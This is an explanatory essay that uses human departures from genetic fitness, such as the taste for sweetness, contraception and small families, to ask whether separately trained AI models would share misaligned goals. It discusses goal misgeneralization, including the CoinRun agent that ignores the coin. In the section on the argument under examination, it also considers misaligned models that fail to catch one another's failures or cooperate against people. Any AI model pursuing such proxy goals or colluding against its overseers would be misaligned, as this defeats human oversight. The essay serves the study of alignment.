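# Human departures from genetic fitness and whether AI models would share the same wrong goals

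## What would it mean for a whole species to have the wrong goals?

Natural selection spreads inherited traits that help their carriers, or their carriers' relatives, to reproduce. It shaped the human brain, and so shaped what people want. Yet people don't, on the whole, want what selection favoured. They enjoy sweeteners that have no nutritional value, have sex with contraception and work for status that brings them no extra children. Nearly everyone shares some departures of this kind, but people also differ a great deal in what they care about, from religion to money to the treatment of strangers.

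People who work on AI safety often use this example because training an AI model resembles natural selection. Developers train a model by adjusting it many times to improve its score on some objective, rather than by writing its goals into it directly. Natural selection also kept what scored well, in its case on genetic fitness, yet it produced creatures that wanted other things. The human case might therefore offer clues about what trained models will come to want, and about whether models trained separately by different companies would end up with the same wrong goals or different ones.

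A goal is "wrong" here if it departs from what the process selected for, though it may still be a good goal to have. Evolution has no purpose that anyone could violate. Lionel Page (2026) makes this point in *What AI progress teaches us about human psychology*, but still uses the metaphor of evolution as a designer.

### What selection favoured

As a first approximation, selection favoured having many surviving offspring. But a gene can also spread through the offspring of relatives, who are more likely than average to carry copies of it. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that a gene for helping a relative can spread when the number of extra offspring the relative has, multiplied by their relatedness r, exceeds the number the helper loses. Relatedness is the probability that two animals share a gene at a given place in the genome because both inherited it from the same ancestor. The Stanford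 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* gives r as 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for full cousins.

Suppose an animal gives up one offspring to help its sister raise three more. The gain is 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 and the loss is 1, so the tendency to help can spread. If the animal does the same for a cousin, the gain is only 3 × 1/8 = 0.375 and the loss is still 1, so the tendency dies out. *The Evolution of Altruistic Behavior* (Hamilton, 1963) gives the example of an animal that, acting on this principle, would give its life to save more than two brothers, but not for fewer.

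Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, gave the name inclusive fitness to an organism's effect on the copies of its genes in later generations, through its own offspring and, weighted by relatedness, those of its kin. Some of Hamilton's successors call inclusive fitness the design objective of all social adaptation, a claim that Birch (2017) examines in *The inclusive fitness controversy*. The comparison with AI requires only that selection favoured traits roughly to the extent that they raised inclusive fitness.

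No animal has to calculate any of this. If relatives tend to live close together, an animal that helps whoever is nearby will mostly help relatives. Nearness is then a proxy, meaning something that went along with fitness in past conditions and that the animal came to respond to for its own sake. Proxies can fail. Cuckoos exploit one such failure by leaving their eggs with other birds, which care for the young in their nests whether or not those young are their own.

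### Why people have drives and not a wish for fitness

Human motivation appears to work in much the same way. People have drives, such as hunger, sexual desire or the wish for status, that operate without any estimate of their effect on fitness. The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides gave the standard account in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), writing that individual organisms "are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". Over many generations, selection built the mechanisms that now produce people's behaviour, but it did not tailor them to any particular person's situation. Tooby and Cosmides give the example of a woman called Susan salting her eggs. They argue that we should ask what mechanism makes people like salt, and how that mechanism fitted the body's need for salt and the chances of finding any in the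 Pleistocene. On their view, it is a mistake to ask how Susan is raising her fitness.

Not every evolutionary biologist accepted this. Some treated organisms as striving for fitness in whatever circumstances they meet, which would leave a much smaller gap to explain. In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) replied that an organism's genes are fixed at conception, and that past selection assembled them with no information about the world the organism would live in. Except by luck, then, behaviour can suit present conditions only to the extent that they resemble past ones. Where they differ, the result is evolutionary mismatch, in which a trait that served fitness in the environment where it evolved serves it less, or harms it, in a new one. The psychologist Steven Pinker, writing in *Discover*, lists adoption of unrelated children, vows of celibacy, pornography and heroin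 among the behaviours that are hard to explain if people are fitness maximizers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* is the best-known discussion in AI safety of why selection didn't produce people who want inclusive fitness and work out the rest. It describes a single criterion that splintered into "a thousand shards of desire". Yudkowsky thinks a creature that wanted only fitness is possible in principle. It would eat because it knew that starving organisms leave no descendants, and it would drop any food that stopped helping. But long before any animal could reason about distant consequences, animals learned from reward, and the events that felt rewarding were ones that happened to go along with reproduction. An animal can learn which prey tastes good, even though it can't foresee that fat eaten in autumn will carry it through winter to mate in spring. When human ancestors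 later became able to plan, evolution connected planning to the rewards they already had, since that was a far smaller change than rebuilding the brain around a concept nobody had until the twentieth century.

Tooby and Cosmides are more pessimistic than Yudkowsky about whether a goal like "maximize your fitness" could be built into a computational system. They think it is probably impossible. Page similarly says that computing the fitness consequences of every possible act would take so much computation that it is likely beyond any nervous system. If humans lack this goal because evolution changes brains clumsily, an engineer with better tools might avoid the problem. If they lack it because fitness is unusually hard to compute, a model trained on an easier objective might learn that objective. In either case, the human record would be a poorer guide to AI than it first appears.

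### A small case in a trained agent

Machine learning researchers call this kind of gap goal misgeneralization. It occurs when a trained system keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. In one, the researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and dodges obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Only the coin earned a reward, and in training it was always at the far right. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still ran and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. Going right had always led to the coin during training, and was apparently an easier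 goal to learn than getting the coin.

Under Langosco and colleagues' formal definition, behaviour counts as misgeneralization only if it earns low reward in the new conditions and looks more like the pursuit of some goal than like an undirected mechanism. This excludes an agent whose behaviour merely becomes incoherent. The definition does not identify exactly which goal an agent has, so they ran further tests to check that this one was moving right and not heading for the wall beside the coin.

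In a later replication, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), the trained agent picked up the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small difference may come from skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than from pursuing the coin. Varying the coin's position during training can weaken the effect. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, scattered the training coins over the rightmost fifth of the level and got an agent that handled coins anywhere in it.

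These early results from small neural networks in an arcade game show that the phenomenon exists, but not how common it is in large models. They give a concrete example of the parallel that Langosco and colleagues draw with people, who care more about food or love than about the number of their descendants. Whether "misgeneralization" is the right word for the human case is disputed. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, point out that if a system plans with a faulty idea of what is rewarding, better prediction can make things worse, because the system pursues the wrong goal more competently. People are in a similar position, since their intelligence lets them invent new foods and drugs.

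### Shared departures and individual ones

The CoinRun example involves only one agent. In a species, or a group of AI models, the gap between the members' actual goals and the goals they were selected for has two parts: a systematic departure, which all members share, and an idiosyncratic departure, which varies from member to member and averages out across the group.

Statistics offers a simple way to split them. Give each member a score d for how far it departs from the target, with zero for no departure and a plus or minus sign for the direction. Let m be the group's mean score. Each d is then m plus that member's own deviation from m. Square the scores and average them. The cross terms vanish, because deviations from a mean sum to zero, and what remains is

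average of d² = m² + variance.

The m² term is the shared part and the variance is the individual part. Here are two groups of five, with scores invented for illustration:

| Scores | Mean | Variance | Average squared departure | Shared part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6, 5, 5 | 5 | 0.4 | 25.4 | 98% |
| −3, 4, 0, 5, −6 | 0 | 17.2 | 17.2 | 0% |

All members of the upper group miss the target in the same direction and by about the same amount. In the lower group, four out of five miss, some of them badly, but they have no departure in common.

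The formula can mislead. Scores of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 25 also have a mean of 5, so one unusual member can produce a "shared" departure that the other four don't have. Nobody has a scale for scoring human goals this way, so any percentage for the human species would be a guess. The split is useful mainly for distinguishing shared departures from individual ones.

Researchers apply the same arithmetic to AI models, though not always to the same question. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) takes the squared gap between language models' scores and a reference value and divides it among the choice of model, the wording of the prompt, the item and the case under assessment. One of its aims is to distinguish errors that a different model or prompt would fix from biases that persist across models. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) uses the terms bias and variance to describe how consistent a single model's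 errors are. Anthropic, the AI developer, describes this as a contrast between systematic misalignment and incoherence. A model could be perfectly consistent in that sense and still have a goal that no other model has. Comparing goals across separately trained models requires something closer to the classical variance, which statisticians estimate by training again from a different random start or on different data.

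The word "same" is also ambiguous. Two agents can have the same drive, meaning that each wants the same kind of thing for itself, or they can want the same outcome, meaning that one state of the world would satisfy both. Two people who each want to be the most admired person in town have the same drive, but at most one of them can succeed. Two parents who want their daughter to recover from an illness want the same outcome. The distinction applies to AI as well. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, a model that cares only about the reward for its current actions generally has no common goal with other instances that care about theirs. The distinction also affects the arithmetic above, because the departure looks largely shared if people are scored on how much they want status for themselves, but individual if they are scored on who they want at the top.

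### The argument under examination

If separately trained models had the same misaligned goals, people could not safely rely on one model to catch another's failures. *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* (Hubinger, 2020) argues that if AI systems are similar, the alignment of the first advanced AI would largely determine the alignment of later ones. If the models' goals differed, one model's failure would reveal less about the others, but the models would have less reason to cooperate against people.

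The human case enters as evidence about which of these to expect. No single standard statement of the argument seems to exist, so the version here is a reconstruction:

1. Natural selection favoured inclusive fitness.
2. People depart from inclusive fitness in ways that they share.
3. People also differ from one another in what they value.
4. The training of AI models resembles this history closely enough for the pattern to carry over.
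5. So separately trained AI models would share some misaligned goals and differ in others.

The conclusion is very weak as it stands, because almost any collection of models with misaligned goals would share some and differ in others. It would be informative only if it specified what proportion of the goals are shared, or which ones. That would require a stronger fourth premise. Training and evolution would both have to produce proxies, and the way developers train models would also need counterparts to what made human drives common to the species and to what made people differ.

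## Why do people like sweetness even when it no longer helps them?

People who write about AI safety often use the taste for sweetness as an example of a drive that can now be satisfied without its original benefit. *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's version of this example. In their account, selection favoured early humans who enjoyed sugar because it led them to energy-rich food, and their descendants later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies no energy. There is enough research on sweetness to check how much of this account is true.

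### From the tongue to the brain

Some taste bud cells have a sweet receptor, a pair of proteins on the cell's surface that sugar molecules can bind to. When a sugar molecule binds, the cell signals to a nerve fibre. The signal travels to the brain stem, and from there to regions that identify the taste and regions that make it pleasant. The receptor responds to any molecule that binds to it in the right way, including sucralose, regardless of how much energy the molecule provides. Cats, whose sweet receptor doesn't work, show little interest in sugar.

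The pleasure of sweetness depends partly on opioids that the brain produces. *The Regulation of Energy Intake in Infancy* reports that sucrose, or table sugar, activates this system so strongly in infants that medical staff give it to them to relieve pain during injections. A pleasant taste makes a person more likely to seek out the same food again. Real sugar also brings a slower reward as the body absorbs it, so taste is only part of what people get from a dessert.

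This arrangement worked well where sugar was scarce, because children seldom found enough of it for an upper limit on their liking to matter much. *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits* (Armitage, Iatridi and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual account, that sugar is a quick and safe source of energy and an inborn liking for it draws growing children to breast milk and fruit. *Flavor Perception and Preference Development in Human Infants* (Forestell) describes a related hypothesis that an inborn dislike of bitterness kept children away from poisons.

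The sweetness of refined sugar is still an accurate sign of energy, but most people who eat it are no longer short of energy. Sucralose tastes sweet but provides no energy. It is the clearer example of a detached proxy, because people often choose diet drinks to keep the sweet taste while avoiding the calories that made it worth seeking.

### Mismatch and exaggerated signals

In *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It*, Lloyd, Rao and colleagues (2024) ask for claims of evolutionary mismatch to be backed by evidence of a trait's effects in both the old environment and the new one. Their clearest example is insects that lay their eggs in water and find it by the polarized light its surface reflects. Solar panels give an even stronger reflection. In experiments, the insects preferred the panels to water and laid their eggs on them, where the young could not survive. Adding white borders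 made the panels 10 to 26 times less attractive.

For these insects, a solar panel is a supernormal stimulus, an artificial cue that draws a stronger response than any natural one. The term fits sweets and soft drinks less well, though writers often apply it to them. Honey is about four-fifths sugar and cola about a tenth, so foragers could already find food far sweeter than a soft drink. Since then, sweet food has mainly become cheaper and more plentiful.

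Stronger sweetness does not reliably please people more. Armitage and colleagues describe a large group whose liking for sugar water peaks at 0.25 moles per litre (about 86 grams, a little less than in cola) and falls at higher concentrations. Sugar mixed with fat, as in ice cream, may be closer to a true supernormal stimulus, since people who dislike strong sweetness will tolerate it when the food also contains fat.

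### How much of the liking do people share?

The best evidence that people share a liking for sweetness comes from newborns, who have had almost no chance to learn it. According to *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, the researcher Steiner first described newborns' facial reactions to different tastes in the early 1970s. Sugar tends to make them smack their lips and move their tongues, while bitter quinine makes them gape. Apes, horses and rats make many of the same movements.

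For *Neonatal facial expressions in response to different qualities* (1983), researchers filmed 23 newborns as they tasted water, two strengths of sugar solution, and solutions of urea and quinine. The people scoring the films did not know which liquid a baby had tasted. Some facial movements appeared with every liquid, but others consistently accompanied one taste and became more frequent when the solution was stronger. Other researchers have seen such reactions in infants before their first feed.

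However, a baby's face is not a perfect guide to what it feels. Hübner, Töle and Meyerhof (2013), in *Taste and nutrition. 3. Development of taste preferences and aversions*, note that babies born without a functioning cerebrum make the same faces. The brain stem must therefore be enough to produce them, and a baby might make them without enjoying anything. Infants up to six months old also make, on average, only three to five percent more "liking" expressions for sugar solution than for water.

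Adults differ in how much they like sweetness. Armitage and colleagues report that studies in Europe, North America and Asia have found the same three patterns: extreme sweet-likers enjoy a solution more the sweeter it gets, moderate sweet-likers prefer a medium strength, and sweet-dislikers enjoy it less as the sugar increases. This suggests that people across cultures share a range of responses rather than a uniform liking. Comparable data from people who still live by foraging would be more relevant to the conditions in which the taste evolved.

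In one experiment in *Sweet-taste liking is associated with preference for less risky and immediate rewards*, 100 people rated five sugar solutions, and the researchers classed 28 as likers and 72 as dislikers by their response to the strongest. Both groups found the solutions equally sweet. The label "disliker" is somewhat misleading, because on average the dislikers rated four of the five solutions positively and enjoyed the middle-strength one about as much as the likers did. On average they disliked only the strongest, which had well over twice as much sugar as cola, rating it −16 compared with the likers' +51.

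The share of people in each type depends heavily on how researchers define the types. *Individual Differences in Sweetness Ratings and Cross-Modal Aroma-Taste Interactions* classifies 16.3% of its participants as likers, 42.6% as neutral and 41.1% as dislikers. An earlier review that it cites averaged results across several methods and found 48.5% likers and 48.2% dislikers, with hardly anyone in between.

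Nearly everyone may keep an inborn delight in sweetness, even when they have learned to prefer different amounts of it. In *Learned Liking Versus Inborn Delight*, adults drank juice at the sweetness they preferred and at a level they considered undrinkable. They noticed the tongue movements typical of newborns at both levels, but enjoyed those movements only when the juice was too sweet to drink.

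Twin studies estimate how much of the variation in people's liking for sweetness comes from genes. Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins in how much they enjoy a sugar solution, genes probably explain part of the variation. Armitage and colleagues cite work on 663 British twins and 146 members of Finnish families, in which genes accounted for about 41 to 49% of the variation in liking for strong solutions. An American study of 572 people used a weaker solution and found 27%.

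These percentages measure how much of the variation in liking sweetness comes from genetic differences between people, not how inborn the liking is. If everyone carried identical genes for it, genetic differences would explain none of the variation, however innate the liking was. Lloyd and colleagues note that, in general, strong selection in one direction uses up the heritable variation in a trait. Twin studies therefore address only the part of the departure from fitness that varies between individuals, which is the variance in the earlier formula. Evidence for the shared part has to come from newborns and from comparisons across populations.

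### What sugar does to health

Liking sweetness a lot does not reliably make a person fat. *Effects of Sweet-Liking on Body Composition Depend on Age and Lifestyle*, a study of British and American adults, disputes any simple connection between the two. The evidence about what happens when the sugar supply changes is better.

Britain rationed sugar from the Second World War until September 1953. In *Exposure to sugar rationing in the first 1000 days of life*, Gracner, Boone and Gertler (2024) treated the end of rationing as a natural experiment, an event that sorts people into groups much as an experimenter would. Children conceived before rationing ended spent some or all of their first 1,000 days after conception under it, while those conceived just after it ended spent none.

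The researchers compared these groups as adults, using data from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Early rationing reduced the risk of type 2 diabetes by about 35% and delayed its onset by four years. It reduced the risk of high blood pressure by about 20% and delayed its onset by two years. Rationing in the womb alone accounted for about a third of the reduction in risk.

Later work extended the result to other outcomes. *Exposure to sugar rationing in first 1000 days after conception* (Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found a 20% lower risk of cardiovascular disease among people who had lived under rationing in the womb and for one to two years after birth. *Early-Life Sugar Restrictions Reduce Genetic Disparities in Adult Adiposity* (Gracner, Boone and colleagues, 2026), a working paper on body fat in 46,914 adults, found that rationing from conception to age two made a person 3.2 percentage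 points less likely to be obese in their fifties, a fall of about 30%. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and it defines obesity as being at least as fat as the fattest tenth of the adults who never lived under rationing.

It is less certain how much of the benefit came from restricting sugar itself. *Reassessing the causal interpretation of the UK sugar-rationing natural experiment* (Cirillo, 2026) criticizes a cancer study by Chen Zhu and Weilong Zhang that used the same event, and several of the criticisms also apply to the diabetes study. Household sugar intake was about 41 grams a day in early 1953, about 63 by the third quarter and about 72 after rationing ended, so most of the rise came before the September cutoff. Babies' ration books also included sugar and sweets, at first for the mother's benefit, and the instructions for the government's dried milk called for added sugar.

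In *Reply to Cirillo*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) moved the cutoff back to June and then to March and got nearly the same results. They agreed that they had described the infants' allowance too strongly, but defended their estimates as effects of the rationing regime, not of a measured dose of sugar. The diabetes result should probably be read the same way, because sugar was not the only part of the diet that changed. Families bought about 13% more butter, margarine and lard in the year after the cutoff than in the year before.

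Sugar rationing may have slightly altered people's drive for sweetness. *Dietary sugar exposure in early life* reports that people who spent the longest under rationing as infants had a weaker preference for sweet foods as adults.

### Does any of this reduce the number of descendants?

Developing diabetes at 60 is bad for the person, but by that age nearly everyone has had all their children. Lloyd and colleagues would still call such a disease a mismatch, because they count harm to welfare as "detrimental", as well as harm to fitness. That definition is sensible for doctors but too broad for a comparison with what selection favoured, where an illness matters only if it lowers inclusive fitness.

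Illness late in life could reduce genetic fitness indirectly. A sick grandmother may be less able to help raise her grandchildren, or may need help that would otherwise have gone to them. Under Hamilton's weighting, a grandchild who is never born for this reason counts half as much as a child of her own. The reduction in fitness is real but probably small.

Obesity earlier in life can reduce fertility more directly. It can disrupt ovulation and lengthen the time a couple needs to conceive, and obese men tend to have lower testosterone. But sugar is only one cause of obesity, and where contraception is common, most couples have far fewer children than they could. A woman who takes ten months to conceive instead of five may still have the two children she wanted. She has fewer only if the delays use up her fertile years or lead her to give up. Where food is scarce, sugar may well have the opposite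 effect, because women with too little body fat stop ovulating and extra calories can restore their fertility.

The rationing studies don't show whether sugar affects family size, because they measured only disease and body fat. UK Biobank asks participants how many children they have had, so researchers could in principle look for an effect by making a similar comparison of people conceived before and after rationing ended. Even a clear result would cover only one country in one period.

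Sweetness is therefore a good example of a proxy that people want for its own sake, even without the energy that once made it useful. It is a weak example of lost fitness, because although refined sugar probably harms people's health, it mostly does so too late to affect how many children they have. Someone who drinks diet cola every day satisfies her desire for sweetness without getting any nutrition from it, and may well have as many children as she would have had otherwise.

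## Why do people want sex but use contraception?

Contraception separates sex from pregnancy, so it bears much more directly than diet cola does on what selection favoured.

### Why nobody needed to want descendants

Before reliable contraception, healthy couples who often had sex usually had children, whether or not they had planned to. The parents' attachment to the infant then led them to feed and protect it. Neither sexual desire nor this attachment requires any idea of descendants, yet where people do not deliberately limit births, women have about six children on average.

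Under those conditions, also wanting as many descendants as possible would have made little difference. That desire might have helped someone choose a partner or time a birth, but a person without it would still have had most of the same children. Natural selection for it was therefore weak.

With contraception, a couple can have sex every week for thirty years, enjoy it as much as their ancestors did, and have no children. People still become attached to infants, but mostly after the infant is born. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* lists this mismatch, called "adaptive lag", among the main evolutionary explanations of small families.

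That explains how people can have small families, but not why they want them. Couples can stop using contraception when they like, and people limited births long before modern methods existed. Governments that want more births have found preferences hard to change. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Fécondité mondiale* (2026), South Korea spent nearly $270 billion over sixteen years to encourage births without stopping the decline. China introduced a 13% tax on condoms in January 2026, and it pays parents about $500 a year for each child under three.

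### How far births have fallen

The United Nations estimates that about 874 million of the world's 1.9 billion women aged 15 to 49 were using a modern method of contraception in 2021. The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime if current birth rates at each age continued. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the world rate at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990.

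A population needs a fertility rate of roughly 2.1 children per woman to keep its size without migration, and 136 countries and territories are now below that level, compared with four in 1950. The rate is about 1.6 in the United States and 0.76 in South Korea. The Rio Times's *Latin America's Baby Bust* gives a Latin American average of 1.8. Sub-Saharan Africa still has a rate of nearly four.

Very low fertility has spread beyond rich countries. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* reports 2025 rates of 0.87 births per woman in Thailand and 1.01 in Colombia. These figures come from *Terra Incognita*, a paper by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick. They estimate that the world rate for 2026 is at most 2.19, just under the 2.20 they think is needed to replace the population, given higher death rates in poor countries. The UN projects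 2.23. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick accept that the gap is within measurement error.

Births have fallen more than the number of surviving children, because many more children used to die. A woman who had six children and lost three raised the same number as a woman today who has three and loses none. But a woman today who had six would probably raise all six. For fitness, the relevant comparison is with how many children people could raise in present conditions, and most people in rich countries could raise more than they have.

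### Do small families leave more descendants in the end?

The main defence of small families as an evolutionary strategy is that parents with fewer children can give more to each, and those children might do so well that the parents end up with more grandchildren and great-grandchildren. Biologists agree that having as many children as possible is not always the best way to leave descendants. Mace observes in *When not to have another baby* that a "Darwinian demon" reproducing at the maximum rate would not succeed in the real world.

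The defence works only if children from small families have far more children than those from large families, or if their advantage keeps growing over later generations. Suppose one couple has two children and another has six, and every child goes on to have two of its own. The first couple has four grandchildren and the second has twelve. Even if growing up in a crowded family reduces each child's own family by a fifth, the second couple still has 9.6 grandchildren on average.

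A 1995 study by the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan and colleagues examined family size among men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. The men with the most children, more than twelve, had the most grandchildren, but the most common family size was two (Kaplan and Lancaster 2003). Children from large families had lower earning capacity, but they did not have fewer children themselves. The sample was not ideal because the researchers recruited men opportunistically and included no women. Kaplan and Lancaster add that a 2001 analysis of several European and American data sets produced similar results.

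Counting grandchildren might miss a reproductive benefit of having few children. Wealth can pass down a family for a long time, so the extra descendants might appear only in later generations. Several mathematical models suggested that this could happen, but few data sets covered enough generations to test them.

*Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) used such data. The study began with babies born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929 and used official registers to find all their descendants up to 2009. After exclusions, it covered 13,672 people. The data also included how many children these people's parents had and the parents' social position.

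As expected, children from small families were more successful. People from families of seven or more had school marks about a third of a standard deviation lower than people from families of one or two, and incomes about a fifth of a standard deviation lower. (A standard deviation measures how widely a group is spread around its average.) The advantage of a small family was especially large if the parents were already well off, and some of it lasted to the parents' great-grandchildren.

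Having a smaller family did not lead to more descendants. Later generations were no more likely to survive to 16 or marry by 40, and they did not have more children.

To compare family lines that were still growing, Goodman and colleagues also estimated each person's long-term fitness. For every living descendant, they multiplied the number of further children expected for someone of that age, sex and family size by the descendant's relatedness to the original person. If a woman's only descendants still likely to reproduce were two grandchildren, each expected to have one more child, she would score 2 × 1 × 1/4 = 0.5.

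This score rose in a nearly straight line with the number of children a person had, across the whole range and for people from richer and poorer backgrounds alike. The correlation between a person's number of children and their estimated long-term fitness was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. If moderate restraint were the best strategy, the score would have been highest at some middling number of children. People in the study had 1.7 children on average, far below the number that would have maximized their fitness.

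The study covers only people born in one part of one country with a generous welfare state, and it assumes that the birth and death rates of 2009 will continue. It also can't show what would have happened if the same couple had chosen a different number of children. Couples with large families may have been healthier or fonder of children, and may have passed these traits on to their children, which would hide some of the disadvantage of a large family. But the hidden disadvantage would have to be very large to make two children a better strategy than six.

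Other studies confirm that children in larger families tend to do worse. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* used church registers covering three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and found a trade-off between how many children a woman had and how well those children survived and reproduced. Pehlivanoglu (2022) describes a later Icelandic study by Lynch (2016), in which greater reproductive success for parents went with shorter lives and lower fitness for their offspring. These findings are compatible with the Swedish ones, because each extra sibling can slightly reduce a child's prospects while the parents still gain descendants overall, as in the example of the two couples. The trade-off was probably steeper when food was short and many children died.

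The defence therefore mostly fails for modern rich countries, though it may hold in poorer conditions. Kaplan keeps part of it in his own explanation. He thinks people evolved to weigh the number of their children against what they can give each one, because wealth and standing used to help children survive and reproduce. In a modern economy, parents can spend almost without limit on education, which keeps raising a child's income long after it stops raising the number of grandchildren. Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002) conclude that people have fewer children, and produce and consume more wealth, than would maximize fitness.

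### Large families and no families

Most people have fewer descendants than they could, but the size of the shortfall varies widely. *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* reports that women in one Chilean cohort, all past childbearing age, had 2.67 children on average. The most common number was two, and the range was from none to thirteen.

People in the Swedish study had 1.7 children on average, and those with at least one child had 2.3, which implies that about a quarter had none. Some of these people died young, and others never found a partner or could not conceive. Childlessness was especially common among men from poorer backgrounds, which suggests that much of it was not a free choice. Fewer people therefore decide against children than statistics on childlessness suggest, although some clearly do.

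At the other extreme, Amish women in North America and ultra-Orthodox Jewish women in Israel commonly have six or more children. They live in modern economies and could obtain contraception, but their communities value large families. Family size also varies widely with education. Kaplan and Lancaster report that American women aged 35 to 44 in 1990 averaged 2.77 children if they had not finished high school and 1.43 if they had a graduate degree. They attribute nearly all of education's effect to people marrying later and then waiting longer to have children.

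The link between education and family size changes over time. It was weak during the American baby boom after the Second World War. The world fertility rate has more than halved since the 1950s, when it was 4.9 children per woman. Human genes can't have changed enough in two or three generations to explain that, so most of the decline must come from circumstances and culture.

### What selection is doing now

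Differences within a generation could still be partly genetic. Twin studies generally find some genetic influence on family size, though estimates vary between countries and generations. Studies comparing the DNA of very large numbers of people have found variants associated with having more children, each with a tiny effect.

The link between parents' and children's family sizes can also be weak. Goodman and colleagues compared people whose parents had seven or more children with people whose parents had one or two, after adjusting for social position and other early circumstances. Those from the larger families had only 0.05 standard deviations more children, a difference too small to distinguish from zero, but they had 0.11 standard deviations more grandchildren.

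We can use the Chilean figures to estimate roughly how fast selection could raise fertility. The average woman in that cohort had 2.67 children. Women with more children contribute more people to the next generation, so the mother of a randomly chosen child had, on average, more than 2.67. Her average is the cohort mean plus the variance divided by the mean, which is 2.67 + 1.85/2.67, or about 3.36.

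Parents of the next generation therefore had about 0.7 more children than the average woman. Only the heritable fraction of this excess passes to their children:

increase per generation = heritability × 0.7.

If genetic differences accounted for 10% of the variation, selection would add 0.07 children per woman in a generation. At 30%, it would add 0.21. Both percentages are illustrative assumptions. The calculation also assumes that fathers vary as much as mothers, and that the same genes lead to larger families in both generations, which is doubtful when conditions change so quickly. The world fertility rate fell by 1.06 between 1990 and 2024, a little over one generation, which is 5 to 15 times as large as the increase selection would produce.

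Selection may also act on different traits now. When sex reliably led to births, sexual desire raised the number of children people had. Where people control conception, that number depends more on how many children they want and when they start. Any genes that strengthen the wish for children should therefore spread faster than they used to. Selection on the physical ability to conceive may be weakening. *Current global status of male reproductive health* suggests that small families and assisted conception may keep genes for poor fertility in the population.

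Goodman and colleagues report that one of the most consistent findings is selection for having a first child earlier, in both sexes and in both traditional and modern populations. An American study they cite also found selection in women for shorter height, lower cholesterol and lower blood pressure, and described the change as slow and gradual. But starting early is an advantage only if it leads to more children in total or if the population is growing. If two family lines both have too few children to replace themselves, the one that reproduces at 20 shrinks sooner than the one that reproduces at 30.

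Selection on other traits has no consistent direction. *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability* cites a Swedish study in which men who scored higher on cognitive tests at conscription had more children, and an Icelandic study that found the opposite. Selection may therefore favour different traits in neighbouring countries, or reverse before it has had much effect.

### Wanting children for their own sake

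If people had children only because they desired sex, contraception would have reduced births much further. Many couples stop using it because they want a baby. *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment*, an essay on what human evolution suggests about AI, emphasizes that people will go through in vitro fertilization, which bypasses the pleasure of sex because doctors combine egg and sperm outside the body. The essay takes this as a sign that human goals have stayed fairly close to what selection favoured.

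This is partly true. A person who undergoes IVF, at considerable cost, wants a child, often specifically a genetic child. But the desire for children differs from a desire for descendants in two ways.

An adopted child can satisfy the desire for children. Adoptive parents may love a child as much as any genetic parents do, although the child carries no more of their genes than a stranger would. A small number of children can also satisfy the desire. Many people who badly want a first child, and perhaps a second, do not want a sixth. The essay raises the possibility that sixteen descendants feel no better than three. Someone who wanted inclusive fitness would keep wanting more children as long as each one added more to that fitness than it took away by reducing the others' prospects.

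*Indirect lessons from human alignment*, an essay by the blogger dynomight, breaks human motivation into subgoals such as getting food, finding a mate and parenting, and scores how strongly modern people still pursue each one. Parenting gets seven out of ten, but dynomight says the scores are made up, so they aren't evidence of how strong the drive is. The essay is more useful for asking why people fall short of maximizing genetic fitness. They might care too little about parenting, or they might pursue all the normal subgoals quite well and still leave far fewer descendants than they could, because pursuing those subgoals no longer leads to high fitness.

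Some of the apparently inborn desire for children may be learned from culture. Dynomight points out that many people's parents taught them to value having children, and that these people would probably want children less if they had grown up where babies were unfashionable. The large differences between communities and decades in how many children people have support this, though they could also arise if everyone had the same desire but some found it harder to act on.

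### Men who do not donate sperm

Sperm donation gives a clearer test of whether people want descendants as such, because a man can father children this way without raising them, paying for them or even meeting their mothers. According to a comment on *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment*, a determined donor could have hundreds of children, while most men have one or two, and this would raise his fitness by more than 10,000%. The comment estimates an advantage of about 5% for the gene variants that let adults digest milk, which are among the most strongly favoured in recent human evolution. Persuading a brother to donate would also raise a man's fitness, because a niece or nephew counts half as much as a child.

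Hardly any men try to spread their genes. In Discover, Pinker treats those who do as oddities, and his examples are a fertility doctor who secretly used his own semen and the donors to a sperm bank for Nobel Prize winners. Dynomight mentions a Dutch man who may have 1,000 biological children through sperm donation.

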